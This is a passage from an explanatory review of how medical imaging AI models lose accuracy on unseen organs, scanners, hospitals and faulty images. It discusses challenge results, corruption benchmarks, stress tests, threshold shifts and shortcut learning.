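If h is 20%, the score is 0.89. h would have to be about 48% to fully explain a score of 0.681, which is possible for some wide-open glands but unlikely for the whole dataset. When Bokhorst and colleagues removed the lumen, the GlaS scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.04. Their method would have missed any lumen filled with mucus or debris, because those pixels are not white, so the true effect could be larger. The mismatch in definitions probably accounts for part of SegPath's shortfall, and real errors for the rest.

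Komura and colleagues also ran their models on whole slides of stomach and salivary gland tumours. These slides had no reference outlines, so a pathologist checked the results by eye and concluded that the models had probably captured the tumours' characteristic structures. A visual check can catch gross failures, but it does not give an error rate or show how many small areas the models missed.

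### Changing only the organ or only the scanner

The 2024 COSAS challenge tested changes of organ and scanner separately. According to the organisers' plan, *Cross-Organ and Cross-Scanner Adenocarcinoma Segmentation* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2024), all the tissue came from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. In the organ track, one scanner digitised adenocarcinomas from six digestive organs. In the scanner track, six scanners digitised one type of breast cancer. The plan assigned four pathologists to annotate the images in both tracks and two more to review them, so differences in annotation rules should explain little of any drop in performance.

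Each track had 180 images for training, 20 for a preliminary test and 90 for the final test. The training images covered three organs or three scanners, depending on the track. The final test covered those three and three new ones in equal numbers, so half of its images came from organs or scanners used in training.

The COSAS score was the average of Dice and the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two regions by their combined area. Jaccard is stricter than Dice, so COSAS scores are lower than Dice scores for the same outlines. A Dice score of 0.90 on one image corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82 and a COSAS score of 0.86.

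Wilm, Öttl and colleagues won both tracks with nnU-Net, software that automatically configures a U-Net for a dataset (*Domain and Content Adaptive Convolutions for Cross-Domain Adenocarcinoma Segmentation*, 2024). They trained it on the images from both tracks together. Huang, Ji and colleagues trained three networks for each track, leaving out a different organ or scanner each time, and combined their predictions (*Domain-stratified Training for Cross-organ and Cross-scanner Adenocarcinoma Segmentation*, 2024). They came sixth in the organ track and second in the scanner track. Galdran trained a network on one track before fine-tuning it on the other (*Cross-Task Pretraining for Cross-Organ Cross-Scanner Adenocarcinoma Segmentation*, 2024).

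Two other teams designed more specialised networks. *Understanding Stain Separation Improves Cross-Scanner Adenocarcinoma Segmentation with Joint Multi-Task Learning* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learned to separate each stain's colour from its density, so that it could rely on tissue structure when a scanner changed the colours. The team entered only the scanner track. *Adenocarcinoma Segmentation Using Pre-trained Swin-UNet with Parallel Cross-Attention for Multi-Domain Imaging* (Qayyum, Mazher and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image.

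| Team | Organ track, preliminary | Organ track, final | Scanner track, preliminary | Scanner track, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilm and colleagues | 0.7776 | 0.8020 | 0.8858 | 0.8527 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.7625 | 0.7643 | 0.8728 | 0.8354 |
| Galdran | 0.7865 | 0.7607 | 0.8569 | 0.8175 |
| Kim and colleagues | did not enter | did not enter | 0.8775 | 0.792 |
| Qayyum and colleagues | not reported | 0.7469 | not reported | 0.7597 |

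All four teams with both preliminary and final scores in the scanner track did worse on the final test, which covered six scanners instead of four. Kim and colleagues designed their network to cope with colour differences, but their score fell by 0.086, from second-highest of the four to lowest. Chance or selection may explain some of these falls, because the preliminary test had only 20 images and teams could submit several versions.

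Qayyum and colleagues' model was 0.055 behind the winner on organs and 0.093 behind on scanners, which suggests that it adapts less well to new scanners than to new organs. They suggest that it may adapt better to new scanners, as its own score was slightly higher on scanners than on organs. The only data augmentation they describe is flipping the images, which doesn't expose a model to unfamiliar colours.

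The final scores do not show directly how much accuracy the models lost on unseen organs and scanners, because the teams report a single figure for familiar and unfamiliar images together. Da and colleagues planned to publish a fuller analysis in a journal. A rough estimate is possible for the winning model. In an internal test on held-out images from the three training organs, Wilm and colleagues measured a score of 0.8249. If the model did equally well on those organs in the final test, its score u on the unseen organs follows from

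$$\frac{0.8249 + u}{2} = 0.8020 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx 0.78$$

That would be a loss of about 0.05 on new organs. In the scanner track, the winner's final score of 0.8527 was higher than its internal score of 0.8413 on familiar scanners, so there is no sign of a loss. A standard, well-configured network can evidently work on some new scanners, at least when the tissue comes from the same laboratory.

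These estimates are uncertain. In Galdran's cross-validation, scores had a standard deviation of 23 points in the organ track and 18 in the scanner track. If the final test images varied as much, the average over 90 of them would have a standard error of about two points. In the organ track, sixth-placed Huang and colleagues and Galdran differ by 0.4 points, which is far too little to show which method is better. The wide spread also suggests that a model with an average near 0.8 does very badly on some images.

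Huang and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar images more directly by testing each network on the organ or scanner left out of its training. Their results are ordinary Dice scores.

| Left out of training | Dice |
|---|---|
| Stomach | 0.820 |
| Pancreas | 0.827 |
| Colon and rectum | 0.914 |
| TEKSQRAY scanner | 0.896 |
| KFBIO scanner | 0.898 |
| 3DHISTECH scanner | 0.989 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that their method handled new scanners better than new organs, but the comparison has no baseline, and the organ images may be harder. With conventional training, Galdran's cross-validation score was 76% for the organ track and 86% for the scanner track, even though both tests used familiar organs and scanners. Huang's team also used the left-out images to choose the best version of each network, which makes all six scores somewhat optimistic. The score of 0.989 is surprisingly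 high for hand-drawn tumour boundaries, possibly because the scanners imaged some of the same tissue and the network had therefore seen it in training.

One laboratory prepared and stained all the tissue in COSAS, so the competition did not test how models perform on slides from another hospital. It could not reveal a failure like the one Bokhorst and colleagues found on very dark slides.

### A different organ and a different target

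Wilm and colleagues also tried a larger change, training only on the digestive organs and testing on the breast cancer images, two-thirds of which came from new scanners. Their nnU-Net scored 0.757, compared with 0.841 when the training data included breast images from those scanners. Adding a module that adjusts the network to each image's apparent source raised the cross-organ score to 0.790. The module did not consistently help once the training data covered all six sources, and the team left it out of the winning entry.

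The largest drop in score in these studies was on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node slides from people with breast cancer. The U-Net that Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues had trained on colon glands scored 0.937 on CRAG but 0.491 on a subset of Camelyon16. GB-SAM scored 0.740 on the subset, though it may again have been given boxes marking the regions to segment.

Testing on Camelyon16 changed the target as well as the organ. CRAG's outlines mark every gland, healthy or cancerous, while Camelyon16's mark breast cancer that has spread to a lymph node, where the cancer cells may not form glands. A model could therefore outline every gland-like structure in these slides correctly and still score badly. The score of 0.491 is a good reason not to use a gland model to look for metastases, but it overstates how much accuracy the model would lose at outlining glands.

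## What happens when the image itself is faulty or unusual?

A model can fail even in the laboratory that supplied its training data if preparing or scanning a slide introduces flaws, which pathologists call artefacts. In *GrandQC*, Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) used an automatic quality-control tool to map artefacts on slides from 19 pathology departments. The affected share of the tissue varied by up to 20% between slides from a single department. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many developers train on, artefacts covered 2% to 10% of the slide area. The cleanest of the 19 sets was a research dataset whose makers had prepared the slides with unusual care, and Weng and colleagues warn that it does not represent routine work.

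### From tissue to pixels

After a doctor removes tissue, laboratory staff preserve it in a fixative, usually formalin, and embed it in wax. They cut the wax block into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lay each section on glass, stain it, cover it and scan it. *Efficient Quality Control of Whole Slide Pathology Images with Human-in-the-loop Training* (2024) lists faults that can arise during these steps, and this table includes most of them.

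| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | The fixative reaches the tissue late or unevenly | Cells decay, and nuclei lose their sharp outlines |
| Cutting | The blade tears or stretches the tissue, or cuts it unevenly | White gaps, distorted cells, dark and pale bands |
| Laying the section on glass | The tissue folds over itself | A dark strip with little visible detail |
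| Staining | The section takes up too much or too little dye | Colours shift across all or part of the slide |
| Covering | Air stays trapped under the cover glass | A dark rim around a hazy area |
| Handling | Dust, threads, fingerprints or pen ink remain on the glass | Marks partly or completely hide the tissue |
| Scanning | The scanner focuses above or below the tissue | Neighbouring pixels blend and edges soften |
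| Saving the file | The software compresses the image too strongly | Fine texture disappears and blocky edges appear |

Weng and colleagues point out that poor cutting or staining can cause blurred areas, since a scanner cannot focus on every part of an uneven section at once. The scanner itself can also cause blur. When they scanned one hospital's slides on two popular machines, one produced many more out-of-focus areas.

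Even a small blurred area can hide the thin strip of tissue between two glands, and a gland segmentation model may then join the glands into one object.

### How thickness and dye change the colours

The Beer-Lambert law relates the colour of a stained section to the amount of dye in it. If light of intensity I₀ enters a section of thickness d that contains dye at concentration c, the intensity that comes out is

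$$I = I_0 \times 10^{-\varepsilon c d}$$

Here ε measures how strongly the dye absorbs light of a particular colour. The exponent without its minus sign, εcd, is the absorbance. Haematoxylin absorbs more red and green light than blue, so the nuclei it stains look blue-purple.

Suppose a nucleus in a section 4 micrometres thick has an absorbance of 0.30 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.15 for blue, and clear glass has a value of 255 in all three colours. The nucleus's red value is 255 × 10^(−0.30), or about 128. The same formula gives the green and blue values, and it also gives the values for other thicknesses because absorbance is proportional to thickness.

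| Section | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 micrometres | 181 | 161 | 215 |
| 4 micrometres | 128 | 102 | 181 |
| 5 micrometres | 108 | 81 | 166 |
| 4 micrometres, folded into two layers | 64 | 40 | 128 |

According to *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, laboratories cut routine sections between 2 and 5 micrometres thick. In this example, the green value of the nucleus halves over that range, although the tissue has not changed. The three colours change by different factors, so multiplying the whole image by one number cannot undo the effect.

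A 4-micrometre section with a 25% higher dye concentration has the same pixel values as a 5-micrometre section, because only the product of concentration and thickness matters. A model cannot tell from colour alone whether a nucleus is dark because the section is thick, the stain is strong or the nucleus contains more material that takes up dye. Dark nuclei can be a sign of cancer, so this ambiguity may explain why the model that Bokhorst and colleagues tested in Catania labelled dark areas of some overstained biopsies as tumour.

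Real slides follow the law only approximately. Many scanners adjust brightness in a way that stops pixel values from being proportional to light. Thickness can also vary across a large section, as *Color standardization and optimization in Whole Slide Imaging* notes, so one slide may have several of these colour shifts at once.

### X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound

A lower X-ray dose makes the image noisier. If a detector element receives N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. This variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 2% at a quarter of that dose. If the patient is badly positioned for an ordinary X-ray, bones may overlap or fall outside the picture.

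A CT scanner measures X-rays along many paths through the body and calculates the absorbance of each path from the logarithm of its photon count. A metal hip blocks almost all the photons on some paths. If only four get through on average, the count varies by about 50%, and the reconstruction spreads the error across the image as bright and dark streaks. Sharp and smooth reconstruction filters also produce different textures from the same measurements.

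An MRI machine assembles each image from measurements taken over seconds or minutes. If the patient moves during the scan, the measurements become inconsistent and faint copies of the anatomy appear across the image. An examination usually consists of several sequences, which are scans with settings that bring out different tissues. When a patient leaves early, a model designed for four sequences may receive only three. If software fills the gap with zeros, the model's input is unlike anything in its training data.

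In ultrasound, overlapping echoes produce a grainy pattern called speckle. The view depends on how the operator holds the probe, and gas or poor contact with the skin can leave part of the image dark.

### Benchmarks made of simulated faults

Researchers rarely have a good and a faulty image of the same tissue, so they usually add faults to good images by computer. In a corruption benchmark, they take an ordinary test set, apply each fault at several strengths and test the model again without retraining it. ImageNet-C established the method for everyday photographs. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) extended it to 12 medical datasets covering nine kinds of imaging, including tissue microscopy, chest X-ray, CT, skin photography and ultrasound, but not MRI.

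Each dataset received faults suited to its images. Tissue images received air bubbles, stain deposits and blur, breast ultrasound received speckle, and skin images received the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. Each fault had five severity levels. For example, the brightness multiplier might range from 1.1 at the lowest level to 1.9 at the highest.

The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that a common class cannot dominate. The balanced error, BE, is one minus this figure. For each fault c, Di Salvo and colleagues add up a model's extra error over the five severity levels s and divide by the extra error of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the reference:

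$$\text{rBE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\text{BE}_{s,c} - \text{BE}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - \text{BE}^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

They average the result over all faults and express it as a percentage. A relative error of 100 means a model loses as much as AlexNet, and lower is better. The results below are averages over the 12 datasets.

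| Network | Balanced accuracy, original images (%) | Balanced accuracy, altered images (%) | Points lost | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 114.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 148.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 59.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 166.1 |

The ordinary test scores were a poor guide to performance on the altered images. DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, were less than one point apart on the original images and 12.6 points apart on the altered ones. DenseNet121 fell from second place to fourth, behind AlexNet.

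The relative error can also be misleading. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet but has a relative error above 100, and DenseNet121 lost more points than ResNet50 but has the better relative error. This can happen because the benchmark calculates a ratio for each fault before averaging. If a fault lowers AlexNet's score by one point and another network's by two, a value of 200 goes into the other network's average, even though the loss is small.

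How much accuracy a model loses depends on which faults researchers choose and how strong they make them. *MedMamba* (2024) tested its model on blood-cell images altered in several ways, and the most harmful change, a shift in colour temperature, reduced accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.1%. MedMNIST-C applies one fault at a time and gives every fault equal weight, so its averages do not predict a model's accuracy in a hospital, where some faults are common and others rare.

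Training a model on simulated faults can also teach it to handle those faults better than new ones. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet18, which had an average AUC of 0.841 on the altered images. Adding the benchmark's own faults to the training images raised the AUC by 0.092. The gain was 0.040, less than half as large, when they tested the network only on categories of fault they had left out of its training. A general-purpose method of varying the training images gave about the same gain, 0.039.

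*Iterations on a Classic* (2024) needs the same caution. It reports an average error of only 5.6 months for a model that estimates bone age from altered hand X-rays, but the same program generated the alterations for both training and testing.

### A bone-age model that passed external validation

Doctors estimate a child's bone age, or skeletal maturity, from a hand X-ray and compare it with the child's actual age to detect abnormal growth. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024) describes a stress test of the model that won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The University of Maryland team used the version available in December 2021.

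The model did well on unaltered images, and its average error did not differ significantly between 1,425 X-rays from the competition and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a collection outside its training data. The team then rotated, flipped, brightened or darkened the images, changed their contrast or resolution, inverted their black and white values, or added the letter that marks a left or right hand. Of 21 such changes, 15 significantly increased the model's average error, according to a summary in *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*.

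Turning the hand upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report on the team's conference presentation. The average predicted bone age fell by about three years, from 135.2 to 97.8 months. The model also made 30% more clinically significant errors, meaning errors that would change whether a doctor considered a child's development normal, delayed or advanced.

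At the presentation, a representative of 16Bit, which developed the model, asked how often such changes occur in practice. Santomartino replied that some were extreme, but that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and milder changes also increased errors.

The upside-down result is less worrying for a hospital, because staff would notice such an image and software could easily rotate it. A small change in brightness is harder to spot. But the count of 15 out of 21 is only the number of changes that had a detectable effect. With more than 1,000 images in each set, even an unimportant difference can be statistically significant.

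Tests on real X-rays often leave out the faulty ones. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* excluded severely mispositioned, overexposed or underexposed X-rays before comparing the models on images from 7,189 children, so its results apply to images that had already passed a radiologist's check.

### Blur, threads and stretched tissue on prostate slides

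*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test of a prostate cancer model that had been more than 98% accurate on external data. The model labels square patches of tissue, about 150 micrometres wide, as tumour, benign gland or other tissue. The researchers assembled six datasets from four institutions, each dataset containing 120,000 patches that the model had classified correctly, and applied 12 kinds of change to every patch.

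Blur caused errors even at its two lowest levels, which pathologists found tolerable. The model missed 372 of 50,000 tumour patches (0.7%) at the lowest level and 2,476 (4.95%) at the next. The table shows how some other changes affected the F1 score for tumour detection, which was 1.00 before any change.

| Change | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Mirror-image flip | Above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | Above 0.976 |
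| Stretched or distorted tissue | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Synthetic thread lying on the tissue | As low as 0.92 |
| JPEG quality reduced from 80% to as low as 15% | Above 0.95 |

The test included only patches that the model had classified correctly, so image faults could lower the score but not raise it by correcting wrong answers. This exaggerates the net loss only slightly, since the model had been wrong on fewer than 2% of images in its earlier external tests. One of the six datasets came from the model's training data, and every fault reduced accuracy less on that dataset. Developers who test a model by adding simulated faults to its training images would therefore overestimate its robustness.

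A large tumour covers many patches, so missing 5% of tumour patches does not mean missing 5% of patients. Small tumours are more likely to be missed. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues examined errors at a stronger level of blur and found that many of the missed patches contained a single cancerous gland or less. Others showed well-differentiated tumours that look much like benign tissue. A missed tumour is also harder to catch than a false alarm, because the software highlights nothing for the pathologist to check.

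Almost all the false alarms came from benign glands rather than muscle, fat or other tissue. When images were blurred, the model mistook inflamed glands and debris inside the lumen for cancer. Stretching the tissue caused more false alarms than any other change. A possible reason, based on heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model, is that threads and dark spots mostly hid useful features, while stretching seemed to create misleading ones.

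### Do simulated faults match real ones?

Simulated faults are often simpler than real ones. *Improving Quality Control of Whole Slide Images by Explicit Artifact Augmentation* (2024) notes that stress tests have relied mainly on synthetic artefacts, and that blur is relatively easy to simulate by smoothing the image mathematically. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues left out folds because they were too difficult to simulate. A real fold darkens the tissue and hides whatever lies beneath, and it may also lift the tissue out of focus. Tests that apply one simple fault at a time may therefore underestimate the harm, though very strong faults may exaggerate it.

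Weng and colleagues applied existing cancer-segmentation models to selected regions of benign tissue and found false tumour detections caused by real artefacts in 7 of 33 colorectal regions (21%) and 18 of 105 lung regions (17%, although the paper prints 18.1%). After their quality-control tool masked the artefacts, none of the regions contained such an error. A tissue fold also caused a cell-counting model to detect tumour or epithelial cells where there were none.

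These results show that real faults can produce false alarms, including in colorectal tissue, but they do not give a reliable error rate for whole slides. With only 33 colorectal regions, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 38%, and the regions were not a random sample of routine work. Masking removes a false alarm by excluding the area from the analysis, so the model would still miss a tumour under the fold. Weng and colleagues suggest asking a pathologist to review cases with large masked areas.

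Real variation in slide quality also affected an algorithm that detects tall cells, a feature of some aggressive thyroid cancers. *External validation of a deep learning-based algorithm for detection of tall cells* reports an F1 score of 88% for tall-cell areas on slides from outside the development data. The algorithm did worse on thick, dark, damaged or badly scanned sections. It also failed on a few slides that looked rather good, so visible quality does not explain all its errors.

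Frozen sections are unusual but not faulty. When a surgeon needs an answer during an operation, the laboratory freezes the tissue instead of embedding it in wax, and ice crystals can distort the cells. *Segment Anything for Histopathology* (Griebel, Archit and Pape, 2025) describes PathoSAM, a model trained on six datasets of H&E images to outline nuclei. On datasets it wasn't trained on, PathoSAM generally matched or beat rival methods. The one exception was CryoNuSeg, a set of 30 images of frozen sections from ten tissues.

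Griebel and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the change in the tissue's appearance. They also found that some reference outlines overlapped or did not fit the nuclei, which would lower the score of even a perfect model. PathoSAM improved greatly on these images when given repeated corrections, but the researchers generated the corrections automatically from the same reference outlines. The improvement therefore does not show how much of the original error came from freezing and how much from the faulty outlines.

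Another way to test models is to make real faults on purpose. For the test set of their quality-control tool, Weng and colleagues had a laboratory technician reproduce artefacts on glass slides, then scanned and annotated the slides to produce 318 images. This method captures optical effects that a computer simulation may miss, but it can still produce unrealistic faults. The technician used synthetic threads as foreign objects, and the tool mistook 24.6% of the dark-spot and foreign-object area it detected for air bubbles or slide edges. Weng and colleagues say that the threads closely resembled the rim of a bubble and that this confusion is rare on routine slides.

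## Why do diagnostic models lose accuracy when they move to another hospital?

Most diagnostic models in radiology do somewhat worse at a new hospital than at the one that supplied their training data, and some do much worse. AUC typically falls by a few hundredths, but false alarms can increase far more than that suggests, because AUC does not reflect the threshold a hospital uses.

### Measured losses

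Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six recent studies that had tested a CT or MRI model both internally and externally. AUC fell by a median of about 0.03 on external data. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The earlier review is the better guide to how often large losses occur.

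Suleman and colleagues emphasise that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. But the four studies in their review that reported both measures show no such general pattern.

| Model | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and influenza, chest CT | 87.9% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
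| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% | 95% | 68% | 67% |
| Nasopharynx, MRI | 79.5% | 74.3% | 91% | 92.8% |
| Neck fracture, CT | 85% | 86% | 94% | 70% |

Specificity rose in two of the four studies and hardly changed in a third. External sensitivity was above 85% in only two. The 24-point loss comes entirely from the neck-fracture model, whose external test used older trauma patients. That study included 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, and Suleman and colleagues rated its patient selection at high risk of bias. Among the 50 patients without fractures, a specificity of 70% means 15 false alarms, and the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 56% to 81%. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

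A study of mammograms found a larger average loss. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested IAIA-BL, a model that classifies the margin (edge) of a breast mass and then uses the result to predict whether the mass is cancer. IAIA-BL and two comparison models were trained on images from Duke University. Their AUC for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12 on images from Emory University and the software company iCAD.

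The Duke test set had only 78 images, so IAIA-BL's AUC of 0.84 there has a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.94. The intervals for all three sites overlap. Testing three models does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they all used the same images. IAIA-BL's loss in classifying margins is much clearer, as its AUC fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD.

*A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina, 2026) describes a model that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Its AUC was 0.980 on held-out scans from the training collection, 0.914 on 75 scans from a hospital in Iraq (the PhysioNet dataset) and 0.905 on 472 scans from New Delhi (CQ500). The paper calls this performance consistent, but at its fixed threshold the model wrongly flagged 57 of the 275 Delhi scans without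 bleeding, or 21%, compared with about 4% in the internal test.

The strongest evidence that a model can keep its accuracy comes from RADAR, which reads contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou developed it, and their paper appeared in *Science* in September 2026. The Italian newspaper Il Fatto Nisseno reports that RADAR was trained on 424,911 examinations. Its average AUC over 146 findings was 0.913 in the main test and 0.895 at eight external centres. The average was 0.904 on more than 27,000 emergency scans, although the developers had not specifically trained it for emergency use.

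The difference of 0.018 between the main and external tests is small, but the averages cover different findings. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report, the external centres supplied data on between 68 and 136 of the 146 findings. The external figure is therefore too high if the missing findings were harder than average, and too low if they were easier. The average can also hide a serious failure on one finding. If RADAR's AUC for a single finding fell from 0.913 to 0.5 (chance), the average over 146 findings would fall by only 0.003.

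RADAR's external tests were retrospective, using scans that hospitals had already collected. Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans* reports that the developers consider the model suitable only for research until they improve it further and test it in prospective studies.

### When all the scores shift

A model can rank patients as well as before and still give many more wrong answers. Suppose that a model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for healthy patients and mean 2 for diseased patients, both with standard deviation 1. The developers set the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. If a new scanner adds an amount s to every score, then

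$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(1+s) \qquad \text{specificity} = \Phi(1-s)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When s is zero, both measures equal Φ(1), or 84%. The table shows the effect of shifting the scores, including the number of errors in 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

| Change at the new hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms | Missed cases |
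|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 151 | 8 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 0.92 | 293 | 3 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 0.92 | 63 | 15 |
| Extra noise doubles the variance of the scores | 76% | 76% | 0.84 | 228 | 12 |

When every score rises by 0.5, false alarms nearly double, but AUC does not change because the patients stay in the same order. Moving the threshold to 1.5 would restore the original performance. The extra noise makes the scores of healthy and diseased patients overlap more, which no threshold can undo.

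These two problems affect published results differently. A uniform shift moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, whereas greater overlap lowers at least one of them without an equivalent gain in the other. If scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

$$\Delta = \Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

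This distance does not change when only the threshold is wrong. Applying the formula to the models above gives the following estimates.

| Model | Δ, internal | Δ, external |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and influenza, chest CT | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Nasopharynx, MRI | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Neck fracture, CT | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Bleeding in the skull, CT, tested in Iraq | 3.1 | 1.9 |
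| Bleeding in the skull, CT, tested in Delhi | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The COVID-19 model's accuracy changed mostly because its scores shifted relative to the decision threshold. Its sensitivity fell by 4.5 points and its specificity rose by 4 points, but its AUC fell by only 0.01. If the fracture model's scores had simply risen enough to lower specificity from 94% to 70%, sensitivity would have increased from 85% to about 98%. It increased only to 86%, so the model must also have become worse at separating fractured from intact bones.

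The estimates are rough because each relies on a single threshold and real scores are rarely normally distributed. For example, the nasopharynx model's AUC fell by 0.04, more than the small change in Δ implies.

Both problems affected the haemorrhage model in Delhi. If the two groups of scores had only moved closer together, with the threshold at the same distance from their midpoint, specificity would have fallen from 96% to about 87%, and sensitivity from 91% to 77%. Specificity actually fell to 79% and sensitivity to 86%, which suggests that the scores also drifted upwards. On this estimate, the drift accounts for about half of the lost specificity.

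Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina also tested a simpler version of their model on the same Delhi scans. Its AUC was 0.900, compared with 0.905 for the full model, and the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital choosing between them by AUC would have had no reason to prefer either, but at the same threshold of 0.5, the simpler version produced 167 false alarms and the full model 57.

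If a model gives scans lower scores at a new hospital, its specificity rises but it misses more cases, so a test that measures only specificity can miss the harm. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) describes REDMOD, a model that looks for signs of pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken before doctors could see a tumour. Its specificity was 81.3% in an external group of 539 people and 87.5% in another of 80. HealthDay presents these results as evidence that specificity carries over to other institutions, but they do not establish that the model would find as many cancers there.

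Similarly, the external AUCs for RADAR indicate that it ranks patients well at other centres, but a hospital would still need to know how many false alarms and missed cases it would get with a threshold chosen in Hangzhou.

### Models that recognise the hospital

A model may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 300 patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 10 do. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B, has an AUC of

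$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{300}{310} - \frac{700}{1690}\right) = 0.78$$

The two fractions are the share of pneumonia patients who come from hospital A and the share of other patients who do. Because this model has learned nothing about lungs, its AUC is 0.5 within either hospital, and it would do no better at a third.

John Zech and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 with chest X-rays from the United States National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the others. They trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was almost always right. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

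Even if a network can identify the hospital, a pneumonia model may not use this information. To test this, Zech's team changed the mix of training images to vary how much pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals. A larger difference improved the model's score on pooled images from those hospitals but not on images from elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the score on the pooled images changed when the researchers changed how useful the hospital was as a clue.

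Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported a similar failure in COVID-19 models in 2021. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups of patients apart. The models in the study did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals.

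To find out what the models had learned, DeGrave and his colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer. They also trained a second network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into images that the model would classify as positive, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs, but it also changed text markers and the edges of the picture, which have no connection with infection. The altered images add to the maps by showing what kind of change in the influential pixels matters.

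Models can also use a patient's race, age or sex as a shortcut. According to a summary by Suleman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Models that relied on demographic cues did worse in new settings, while those that relied on them less tended to be more accurate and fairer across populations. As with the hospital markers, being able to predict race does not show that a model uses it in diagnosis. The link between reliance on demographic cues and poor transfer is more informative, though models that differ in how much they rely on these cues may also differ in other ways.

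When a model uses demographic traits as a shortcut, its errors can look like the result of a badly set threshold. If a fracture model has learned to give higher scores to people with older-looking bones, it will raise the scores of most patients in a hospital for the elderly, whether or not they have a fracture. This could have contributed to the false alarms in the neck-fracture study. Suleman and colleagues suggest age-related changes in anatomy and differences in scan quality as possible causes.

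The breast-mass study is evidence that models can fail even when they don't rely on the background of an image. For each model, Moffett and colleagues measured the proportion of the most influential image area that lay inside a box drawn around the mass. For IAIA-BL, it was 0.94 at Duke, 1.00 at Emory and 0.92 at iCAD. The model was using the right part of the image at all three sites, yet its ability to classify margins fell sharply at two of them.

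One comparison model, VGG16, used the background far more. On the iCAD images, only 0.16 of its most influential area was inside the box by one mapping method and 0.43 by another. Its margin AUC on these images was 0.72, slightly above IAIA-BL's 0.70. Making a model rely on the mass therefore gave no visible protection in this study. A shortcut could still lie inside the box, for example in the texture that a manufacturer's image processing gives to tissue.

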